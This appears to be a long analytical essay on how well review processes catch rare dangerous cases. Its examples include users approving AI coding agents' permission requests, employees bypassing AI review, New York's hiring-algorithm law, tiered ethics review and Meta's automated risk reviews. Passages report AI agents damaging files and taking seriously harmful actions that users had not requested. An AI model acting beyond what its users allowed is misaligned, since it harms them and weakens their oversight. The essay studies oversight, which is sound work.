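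Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance and so received fewer requests, about 11 on average instead of 18. Its members still approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This result doesn't support the idea that fewer requests automatically lead to better decisions, though the comparison is loose because each person's own rules determined which requests they saw.

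For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software professionals, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. Yet 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, a kind of informal triage that works only if the request makes the danger obvious.

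### Tired, reasonable or out of their depth

A reviewer may approve a dangerous proposal because they are tired, because they made a reasonable but mistaken judgement, or because they don't understand the case. The cause matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

If fatigue is to blame, detection should get worse as reviewers see more cases. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is the clearest sign of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) also attribute misses to inattention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. However, the radiologists did well in a long laboratory session and workload had no effect on New York's clinicians, which is evidence against fatigue. Where fatigue is the problem, fewer requests, fewer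 repeats and shorter sessions should help.

When danger is rare, though, a sensible reviewer would accept some misses. Suppose a warning sign turns up twice as often in dangerous cases as in harmless ones. Where half of all cases are dangerous, the sign raises the probability of danger to 67%, but where only one case in a hundred is dangerous, it raises it to 2%. A reviewer who thinks that approving a dangerous case is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one should refuse whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. So the reviewer should refuse a case with the sign in the first setting and approve it in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

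This excuse weakens as the harm grows. If approving a dangerous case were more than about 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the reviewer should refuse in both settings. Evans and colleagues similarly call the low-prevalence effect sensible in most of life but not necessarily in cancer screening. A reviewer's private incentives can also differ from the organisation's. The banks in Takáts's model reported everything because they were fined only for failing to report. A reviewer who hears every complaint about delay but never learns of a missed danger is instead tempted to approve everything.

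Experiments on remedies suggest that expectations matter, but that people don't search by rational calculation alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Making people answer more slowly did not work, and neither did having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, as the rational account would predict. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Showing reviewers examples of a rare danger will probably help more than telling them it matters a great deal.

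Finally, a reviewer may be alert and motivated but lack the information to judge a case, a problem that rest and smaller queues would not fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell what the script will do without opening it.

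Lack of time can have a similar effect, because checking takes effort that approving doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people handled suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A review form that needs one click to approve and a page of reasons to refuse creates the same imbalance.

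### What an approval rate leaves open

Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users are approving requests by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, though Anthropic's planted commands do support it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and three reviewers each refuse 30, so that each approves 97%.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
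|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and understands it | 97% | 10 | 20 |
| Catches dangers as often as Anthropic's testers | 97% | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| Refuses at random | 97% | 0.3 | 29.7 |

A perfect reviewer, who refused only the dangerous requests, would approve 99%, which looks even worse. An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases deserved refusal, and that number is usually unknown.

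Checking whether decisions change with the case is more informative. Users who reject 39% of plans are evidently reading them, although they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger. Yan's participants clearly distinguished between phoning an airport and announcing a trip publicly. It would be a bad sign if a review office approved newsletter tools and benefit-scoring systems at the same rate, after the same number of questions.

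Planted cases give the most direct answer, because whoever plants them knows the right decision beforehand. An AI review office could submit a fictitious benefit-scoring system described as help with paperwork, and see whether anyone asks what the scores are for. Evans and colleagues propose using their method routinely to audit radiologists. The office would need a fair number of planted cases to learn much. If reviewers approve ten out of ten, it can be 95% confident only that they catch fewer than about a quarter of such cases. It would also need to keep good records. US airport screeners face regular covert tests, but in 2016 GAO found that incomplete and unreliable data limited how the Transportation Security Administration could use the results. Planting cases may not help reviewers catch more, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over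 having two people read each scan.

Time per case is easier to collect, and very short times can show that a review was inadequate. Kutz recalls a 1996 GAO report that some ethics boards were spending one or two minutes on each review, which is hardly enough to read a trial proposal. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request, but that is long enough for a simple decision, such as whether an assistant should post about a holiday. The board that approved GAO's device showed that a long review is not necessarily a careful one.

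Organisations can also count the approvals they later reverse or regret. Anthropic did something similar with real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Where users approved actions manually, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% where a classifier decided whether to approve them. Users chose between manual and classifier approval themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

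Such counts miss any bad approval that hasn't yet caused visible trouble. A wrongly scored benefit claim could go unnoticed for years if the claimant never appeals. To find such cases, an office could send a random sample of old approvals to a second panel that doesn't know the first decision. GAO's test was in effect a very small version of this. It sent one proposal to three boards, and their disagreement exposed the approval as careless.

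## Do people go around a review that asks too much of them?

A second panel can re-examine only the proposals people submitted. In its article, BCG claims that slow, uniform review pushes frustrated teams into using AI without approval. Many people do use AI at work in ways their employers haven't approved, but it is much harder to show that a demanding review is the reason.

### Five ways to stay out of review

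The easiest way to avoid a review is to submit nothing. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson said the latest annual list included a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI.

People can also use a personal account or device. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"? (2025)* draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose employers banned generative AI. Three of them used it anyway on their own laptops and kept it off company machines. Another interviewee, whom colleagues sometimes report to, had "turned a blind eye" to such use.

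Relabelling means changing how a system is described without changing the system itself. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, describes an employer that published the required audit of its tool under a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover the tool. This is an odd example, because the employer had the tool audited anyway and was probably protecting itself against lawsuits.

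A company could split a project by buying three tools and describing each as office support. One summarises job applications, another scores the summaries and the third books interviews with the top scorers. Only somebody who saw all three would realise that software was choosing whom to interview.

Finally, a team can admit that a system exists but declare it out of scope. Wright and colleagues' project contacted employers about the New York law, and 23 of the 26 that replied said it didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right. US federal agencies make a similar judgement when they decide whether an AI use is high-impact.

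Some AI use goes unreviewed without anyone deciding to avoid review. *From Frontier to Shadow AI (2026)*, a paper about critical infrastructure, points out that AI features are also added to software an organisation already uses. A clerk who clicks a new "summarise" button in the office email program may not know there was anything to submit for review.

An auditor can compare a misleading description with the actual system, or ask a team why it thought a rule didn't apply. When a team doesn't report an AI use, or someone uses AI on a personal laptop, the review office has no paperwork to check, so most of the evidence about these cases comes from asking employees.

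### What employees admit to

The best-known figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries conducted between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Respondents included more than 32,000 workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page.

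The survey asked employees how often, at work, they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Almost half of those who use AI admitted to it. About as many said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into public AI tools. The survey was anonymous, but according to the report, people may still have understated their behaviour.

These behaviours were most common where the rules were strictest:

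| Employer's policy on generative AI, as employees described it | Share of employees | Share of AI users reporting such behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% |
| Policy guiding use | 34% | 56% |
| No policy | 41% | 33% |
| Don't know | 19% | 38% |

The report says this suggests outright bans may be ineffective. But the percentages cover only people who use AI, and a ban may reduce their number. Suppose 60 of every 100 employees use AI where there is no policy, and 20 do under a ban. At the survey's rates, about 20 employees would misbehave without a policy and 13 under the ban, so the ban would have worked fairly well even though the percentage doubled. Employees without a policy also have fewer rules to break. And some employers may have banned AI because they had caught people misusing it.

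Bans can't explain most of the behaviour, because so few people work under one. If AI users are spread evenly across the four groups, about 9% of those who admitted to the behaviour faced a ban. About 47% had no policy or didn't know of one, and a burdensome AI review probably didn't drive most of them to it.

A newer survey, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, covers only university and college employees. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, collected 1,960 responses in September and October 2025. When asked whether they had used AI tools "not provided by your institution" in their work, 56% of respondents said yes.

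A university may allow AI tools it doesn't provide. Only 5% of respondents said their institution discouraged or prohibited AI at work, and nearly half of those who knew of a policy called it permissive. So 56% is probably well above the share who broke a rule. Neither survey's question mentions a review, so an employee could answer yes to both without ever having faced one.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* also summarises industry surveys, which report that most employees use generative AI for work, often without explicit approval. These figures are useful for deciding where to look, but companies that sell software to detect unapproved AI benefit from making the problem seem large.

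The number of dangerous cases reviewers catch depends on which proposals skip review. In the worked example, uniform review catches about 2.2 of the 10 dangerous cases among 200 proposals. If 100 harmless proposals skip review, reviewers have four hours for each of the others and catch 3.9, so avoidance helps. If the 100 that skip are a representative sample, they include five dangerous cases, and reviewers catch about 2.0 of the other five. If they include all ten dangerous cases, reviewers catch none.

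Surveys count people, so they can't show which of these is closest to the truth. The most common tasks in EDUCAUSE's survey were brainstorming, drafting emails and summarising documents or meetings, which look more like the newsletter tool than the benefit system. But someone doing even a harmless task can leak data by pasting a customer list into a public chatbot.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

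Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit every year for any "automated employment decision tool" they use in hiring or promotion. They must also post the results online and notify candidates. Unlike a usual review, the law doesn't require the tool to pass. It sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, although other discrimination laws still apply.

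Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other factors.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and past experience 30% each. The law covers the software. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, the law no longer covers it, as long as nobody uses the score to overrule the other two. Any bias in the software still affects who gets hired, and outsiders can't see the weights.

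In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students working for Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices that a job applicant could find. They spent up to half an hour on each employer. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have notified candidates by email, or put the audit somewhere the students didn't find it. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result private.

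Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer that hasn't posted an audit is breaking the law. The share of covered employers that posted one could be anywhere from 5%, if every employer without a posted audit used a covered tool, to 100%, if none did. The website search can't narrow that range because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

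Some employers are silent because they really don't use the tools. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had decided against using them for New York jobs because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a similar retreat. These employers have changed what they do rather than avoided the rule, and applicants no longer face an unaudited tool.

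Other evidence suggests that some companies hide unfavorable audits. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail this test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

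If employers are hiding results, they have already had the audit done, so its effort isn't deterring them. They are more likely to fear what others will do with the results, and a shorter audit form wouldn't change that. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

#### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office.

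The gap is a good deal of evidence about the quality of the city's checks but almost none about avoidance. As Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the city was not examining employers that had posted none.

The department waited for complaints about the rest, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. They can't see whether an employer uses a tool, let alone how much weight it carries. Even when applicants do complain, the department may not hear about it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

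The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done very little that could have uncovered any. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found it had this power and rarely used it.

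Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, with more money and staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Directly asking employers that have published no audits would reveal more about avoidance than another check of published audits.

### Research that becomes "quality improvement"

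Medicine has had the same boundary problem for longer. Research on patients generally needs approval from an ethics committee, but "quality improvement", meaning work to make a particular service better, often doesn't. A hospital team testing a new way to hand over patients between shifts might reasonably describe the project as either.

Journal editors have seen that researchers can be tempted to avoid ethics review. *Requirements for ethics committee review for studies submitted to Implementation Science* says that authors who called their work quality improvement to avoid the "perceived bureaucratic burden" of review must get retrospective review if they want to publish it as research. *Quality improvement in palliative care* cites a suggestion that unscrupulous researchers may reclassify small studies to escape a slow process.

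Neither source counts how often this happens. The editors were setting a policy, and the palliative care article was passing on a suggestion. Two honest teams could also choose different labels for the same project. Glavinovic, Hingwala and Harris (2022) write in *Quality Improvement in Canadian Nephrology* that it can be hard to know whether a project needs formal ethics oversight, and they offer clinicians an aid for deciding.

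The medical example suggests why a missing middle option might matter. *Quality improvement in palliative care* says that people running these projects have few places to get a formal review in proportion to the risk. If the only choices are a slow committee or no review, a team with a slightly risky project has a strong reason to choose the label that needs no review. A light review track would give the team another option.

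The journal's rule is also a useful safeguard, because researchers can't publish their work as research unless they submit it for review. An organisation could do something similar by refusing to pay for any AI system that has no review number. That would catch a benefit-scoring system bought from a vendor, but not a free chatbot on somebody's phone.

### Is the burden to blame?

Ignorance of the rules is a strong rival explanation. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 46% knew of no policy or guidelines on using AI for work. Even 38% of executive leaders and 35% of technology staff knew of none, which suggests many institutions didn't have one. If so, the remedy is to write rules and tell people about them.

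Missing tools also explain some of the outside use. Among EDUCAUSE's respondents, 56% used outside AI tools, but only 10% said their institution provided none of the AI tools they wanted. So at least 46% of respondents used outside tools while having some of the tools they wanted, though they may still have lacked a particular one. For some of the blind and low-vision professionals, doing without AI meant working more slowly than their colleagues. Those under a total ban had no review to go through.

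People also go around a review for convenience. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Having an official tool evidently doesn't stop some people from using a free one, which may be better or just more familiar.

A 40-hour form or a long wait in the queue gives people a reason to stay quiet about their AI use, and none of this evidence shows that such burdens are harmless. The Melbourne survey compared kinds of policy but didn't report how long any review took. EDUCAUSE asked people who didn't use AI why not, but didn't ask those who used outside tools why they used them. Neither survey can show whether a shorter process would bring people back, because neither followed an organisation through a change in its review.

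Shortening the review might bring back the teams whose projects least need it. A team that submits a proposal loses time and also risks refusal. Suppose a newsletter tool faces a 40-hour review that it is sure to pass, while a benefit-scoring system worth 1,000 hours of staff time faces the same review and a 50% chance of refusal. By submitting, the newsletter team loses 40 hours and the benefits team loses an expected 540. Cutting the review to 15 minutes removes almost all of the newsletter team's loss, but only about 7% of the benefits team's. In a tiered review that sorts correctly, the benefits team would save nothing, because its system would still go to full review.

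So a lighter review could greatly reduce the number of unsubmitted cases but still miss most of the dangerous ones. To get people to submit those, an organisation would probably have to raise the chance of discovery or make approval worth having.

New South Wales would be a good place for a before-and-after test, because it replaced an assessment of more than 40 hours with one that starts with 15 minutes of questions. A rise in the number of registered AI uses wouldn't be enough to show that the shorter assessment made people less likely to avoid review, because the state has also made registration compulsory and AI use is growing. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. If an agency registered 40 of its 100 tools before the change and 90 of its 200 afterwards, the number of registered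 tools would more than double, but the share registered would rise only from 40% to 45%.

A better test would compare each register with purchase records and network logs to find tools that nobody submitted. It would work best if some agencies switched to the short form months before others, so researchers could separate the effect of the form from the general growth in AI use. They would also need to check how risky the newly submitted tools were, because a hundred extra newsletter assistants on the register would look like a success even if the benefit-scoring systems were still missing.

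## Does a lighter track for low-risk cases save effort, and how accurate is the sorting?

Research ethics boards have run tiered reviews for much longer than AI offices have, and researchers have measured some of the results. The lighter routes save time, though in some places less than you would expect from their rules. But different people sorting the same study don't always assign it to the same route.

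### Three American routes

Most US federal agencies that fund research on people follow a shared set of regulations called the Common Rule. *Resident Research in Emergency Medicine*, a primer for doctors in training, explains the three routes a study can take under it. Studies with more than minimal risk go to the full review board. Minimal risk means, roughly, no more risk than people run in daily life or at a routine check-up. A study within that limit may qualify for expedited review, where a single reviewer can approve it. Some studies are exempt, including many surveys and studies of existing medical records. According to the primer, the board, not the investigator, should decide whether a study is exempt.

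The government later revised the rule and widened the exemptions. Institutions generally had to comply from January 21, 2019, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Surveys and interviews used to be exempt only if nobody could identify the respondents or if disclosing their answers couldn't damage them. The University of Southern Maine's *IRB Exempt categories* (2022) lists a third way to qualify: the researcher records identifiable answers and the board does a "limited IRB review" of the privacy protections. A survey that asks named nurses about their drug use can now be exempt, even though they could lose their jobs if their answers leaked. The revision also exempted brief, harmless behavioural experiments with consenting adults, such as solving puzzles in a noisy room.

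Expedited studies also got lighter treatment. Most no longer need continuing review, the board's periodic re-examination of an approved study, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*.

### The British light track

In the United Kingdom, studies that raise "no material ethical issues" can go to proportionate review, in which a sub-committee considers them online or by email instead of at a full meeting. The Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review* sets a target of 21 days for a decision. The target for committee reviews in general is 60 days. *Research Ethics Committee (REC) Application*, a flowchart from 2014, gave proportionate review 14 days.

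Applicants do the first sort themselves, using the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate review toolkit*, a questionnaire that takes no more than five minutes. A single answer can send a study to full review, for example if it involves prisoners, adults who can't consent, highly sensitive interview topics or a delay to patients' normal treatment. Ethics staff then check whether the study qualifies for proportionate review.

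That check matters because applicants often choose the wrong track. In the notice that launched the questionnaire, also titled *Proportionate Review toolkit*, the Health Research Authority reported that many applications for the light track did not meet the criteria. Staff had to transfer them to full review, which delayed them. The notice gives no figure and covers only applications wrongly submitted to the light track. An applicant who needlessly chose full review would have caused no transfer and might have gone unnoticed.

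The share of studies on the light track fell from 33% in 2018 to 21% in 2022, then rose to 30% in 2025. The authority attributes the fall in numbers partly to its work steering studies to the right route and partly to changes in student research.

### How many days the lighter routes save

*A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 55 accredited American institutions and adds figures from 11 institutions that reviewed 822 COVID-19 studies early in the pandemic. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)* covers studies that never enrolled anybody at one academic medical centre.

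| Average days to a decision | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 55 institutions | 11.7 | 20.1 | 40.3 |
| COVID-19 studies, 11 institutions | 10.8 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| One medical centre, studies with no participants | not reported | 51 | 60 |

In the survey, exempt studies got an answer about four weeks sooner than those that went to the full board. Exemption itself probably saves less time than that, because the full board gets the complicated studies, which would take longer on any route.

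During the pandemic, the difference in review time between expedited and full review almost disappeared. Most of the boards in Taylor and colleagues' sample moved COVID-19 studies to the front of the queue, and nearly half held extra or more frequent meetings. Full review can evidently be quick when a study doesn't have to wait for it. So in normal times a light track saves time partly by shortening the wait, and an organisation could get some of the same benefit by holding meetings more often. These institutions were volunteers from a group of leaders in research oversight, though, and other boards might have been slower.

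Britain's lighter track saves less time than the targets imply. The median proportionate review took 20 days in 2025. The Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* gives medians of 28 days for non-commercial studies and 29 for commercial ones across all committee reviews. Those figures include the proportionate reviews, so the gap between the two routes is probably wider than eight or nine days, but it is far smaller than the 39 days between their targets.

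Researchers working in the health service in England and Wales also need approval on governance and legal compliance. The median time for proportionate studies to complete this combined process was 45 days. A light track for ethics can't shorten the other checks, just as a quick AI review wouldn't help a newsletter team still waiting for the security department.

The light track can also get backed up. Applications for proportionate review rose about 30% above normal between August and November 2023, and the median wait reached 26 days in the last quarter of that year, five days over the target.

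Preparing an application sometimes takes longer than reviewing it. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study at 14 American hospitals. The hospitals' teams took an average of 45 working days to submit the application, even though the organisers had given them templates for the forms. The review boards then took 14 days to approve it.

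### What happens to the reviewers' workload

A shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean less work for reviewers, and there is much less evidence on reviewers' hours than on days of waiting. The Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25* puts the unpaid time of committee members in England at more than 75,000 hours in 2024, but doesn't break this down by route. Committees across the United Kingdom gave 3,869 final opinions that year, so the average was at least 19 hours per application, minus any time members spent on amendments to earlier studies.

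The total saving depends on how many cases qualify for the light track and how much less work each one takes. In 2024, 27% of studies went to proportionate review. If each took a quarter of the hours of a full review, the light track would have cut the committees' work by about a fifth. Even if these reviews had taken no time, the saving could not have exceeded 27%. BCG's proposal would put 75% of AI requests in self-service, which could save far more if those requests now take up a large share of reviewers' time.

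Self-service can reduce the number of cases that reach a board. *Self-certification tool formalizes process to decide between QI and research* describes an American board that let staff certify for themselves that a project was quality improvement rather than research, and reports a "stunning drop" in formal submissions. Many of the projects no longer submitted presumably never needed a board, but submissions would also drop if people used the form to avoid review, so the drop doesn't show whether the projects were sorted correctly.

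### When investigators sort their own studies

In 2015 the US government suggested that a web form could determine whether a study was exempt. The final rule didn't require one, partly because no form was in wide use. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal money, had already started testing one.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that ten volunteer universities put 542 studies through the form between 2014 and 2017, and that each university's board classified the same studies independently. Investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to answer the questions and get a decision.

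The form flagged roughly 30% of the studies for features that might need closer review, such as child participants or an instructor studying their own students. It flagged another 120 because investigators' answers suggested they were struggling with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". Only 264 studies, just under half, got through the whole form. The form's result matched the board's for 81% of those.

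The article suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% after adjusting for two causes of mismatch. Of the 50 or so mismatches, at least ten arose because a university's own rules were stricter than the federal ones, and up to 23 arose because investigators misunderstood the exempt categories. It seems fair not to count the mismatches over local rules against the form, since it was never designed to apply those rules, and this raises agreement to about 85%. Excusing the misunderstandings is harder to justify, because a self-service form has to work for the people who fill it in. An AI team is at least as likely to misread a question about "material influence on a decision".

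The published results give a direction for only some of the mismatches, and in those the form was too lenient. In the cases with stricter local rules, the university wanted more review than the form indicated. The form's most important weakness was that it didn't screen properly for sensitive information, such as crimes or drug abuse, in studies that could identify participants. The designers have since changed it to refer such studies to the board. They also moved the disqualifying questions to the start, and in a demonstration an investigator learned in under four minutes that a project was ineligible.

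Even 81% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 264 studies the boards considered exempt. If they considered 80% exempt, a form that labeled every study exempt would have matched their decisions almost as often. The problem is worse when dangerous cases are rare. In the worked example with 200 proposals, triage missed three of the ten dangerous ones and still put 89% of all proposals on the right route. Sending every proposal to the light track would have put 95% on the right route but missed all ten dangerous ones. An AI office that tests its triage form should therefore report the share of dangerous cases it catches separately from overall agreement.

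Some universities now use such forms for real decisions. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) warns investigators that the form works only if all their answers are accurate, and it excludes projects where anyone on the team has a conflict of interest. This removes some of the people with the strongest reasons to slant their answers, but any investigator who wants to start sooner still has a mild reason to do so.

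### When boards disagree with each other

The partnership's pilot treated the board's classification as the right answer, but boards don't always agree with each other. Patel and colleagues followed a study that asked nurses to note everyday failures on their wards, such as missing equipment, on pocket cards. All 14 hospitals received the same protocol. One accepted the approval of the university that organised the study, and the other 13 had their own boards review the protocol. Eleven of those used expedited review, and two sent the protocol to the full board.

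Two of those 13 boards picked at random would have chosen the same route 72% of the time. One low-risk study can't establish a general rate, and the boards were choosing between different routes from those in the pilot. Still, the 72% figure makes the form's 81% look better. All the boards approved the protocol without changes, so the two full reviews seem to have been more scrutiny than it needed.

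Patel and colleagues also describe a much more prominent disagreement, over a Michigan project that introduced evidence-based practices to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters. The board at Johns Hopkins considered the project exempt. After the results came out, the federal office for research protections said that Johns Hopkins and the participating hospitals should have obtained full board approval and patients' consent. Under the office's reading, the project had clearly been sorted into too little review. That finding was about what the rules required, and it doesn't show that the project endangered anyone. AI offices could easily confuse breaking a rule with creating a danger when they count a form as wrong because it departed from policy.

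Review committees also disagree on final decisions. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, researchers sent one trial of newborn care to 12 British committees that did not know they were being compared. Three rejected it because it would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out, while the other nine didn't reject it for that reason. GAO's undercover test found a similar split over an invented device, so full review doesn't settle how dangerous a case is.

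Committees can also take very different amounts of time to reach the same decision. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on two protocols that together went to 34 boards. No board objected, but the time to a final vote ranged from zero to 130 days.

The Health Research Authority runs its own exercise to find such differences, in which several committees review the same project. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes and proposed a score based on how far committees raised the same main themes. One weakness, according to the neonatal study, is that committees know the exercise is a test, so they may review the project more carefully than usual or treat it as a formality.

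### The harm that boards don't look for

These studies all compare one classification with another. None followed participants in exempt studies to see whether anyone was harmed, and the rules give institutions little reason to check. Under the Common Rule, as described in a Federal Register (2024) notice about extending it to the national service agency AmeriCorps, the main duties apply to non-exempt research. For that research, an institution must formally promise to comply and, where the rule requires it, certify that a board has approved the study. If a participant in an exempt survey loses a job after a data leak, the board may never hear about it.

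The lack of known disasters is therefore weak evidence that the sorting is safe. A serious injury would probably come to the attention of a hospital, a lawyer or a newspaper, but embarrassment, distress and small breaches of privacy are easier to miss, and these are the harms a survey is most likely to cause.

It is also unclear whether fuller review would have prevented them. Taylor and colleagues call measuring the quality of board review a perpetual challenge. To learn whether exemptions cause harm, researchers would have to compare participants across many similar studies that took different review routes. If they checked 300 randomly chosen exempt studies and found no serious harm, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of exempt studies involved serious harm.

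The pilot's form at least keeps records, so boards could review the studies that investigators cleared on their own. An AI office could use similar records to check what happened to its self-service projects a year later.

### Meta hands most reviews to software

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to go much further than any ethics board by automating up to 90% of its risk assessments. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported the plan for the broadcaster NPR in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, using internal documents. Meta's staff had previously reviewed almost every new feature for risks to privacy, children and public debate before launch.

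Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but manual review is no longer the default, and the documents left the product team to decide whether to request it. British ethics staff check the applicant's choice of route before anyone relies on it, whereas at Meta a person might never review a feature that an engineer wrongly thought was routine.

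Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people, and the handling of violent content and falsehoods. Each of these risk categories could include trivial changes, so the plan doesn't quite contradict the statement, but it relies heavily on the questionnaire.

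Current and former staff objected, several of them anonymously. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", though he accepted that automation could streamline reviews to a point. A former executive expected that launching more products with less opposition would cause more harm. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought automated flags could cut duplicated work if people checked the system.

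EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Human reviewers also miss risks, so the relevant comparison is with what Meta's reviewers caught before.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. The cuts complicated the company's earlier case that automation frees experts for hard problems. Low-risk updates would now get an AI review and a later audit by people, while people would still review high or novel risks. Molla, in *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*, quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer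 for products, said the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas.

If routine reviews had taken half the team's hours and Meta halved the team after automating them, the hard cases would get no more time than before. Meta hasn't published the hours per case, so outsiders can't tell whether hard cases now get more time.

Meta's most recent account is Protti (2026), *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact problems. The software also fills in forms, which used to take experts hours, and scans products for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Such early warnings could improve on the old process, in which reviewers might not see a feature until it was nearly finished.

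Protti describes the results as clear but gives no error rates. If Meta conducted 20,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, wrongly clearing just 1% of the automated ones would let 180 risky changes through. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, so it should already know how often its auditors disagree with them and whether they find them too lenient or too strict.

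## How have dangerous cases ended up on the light track?

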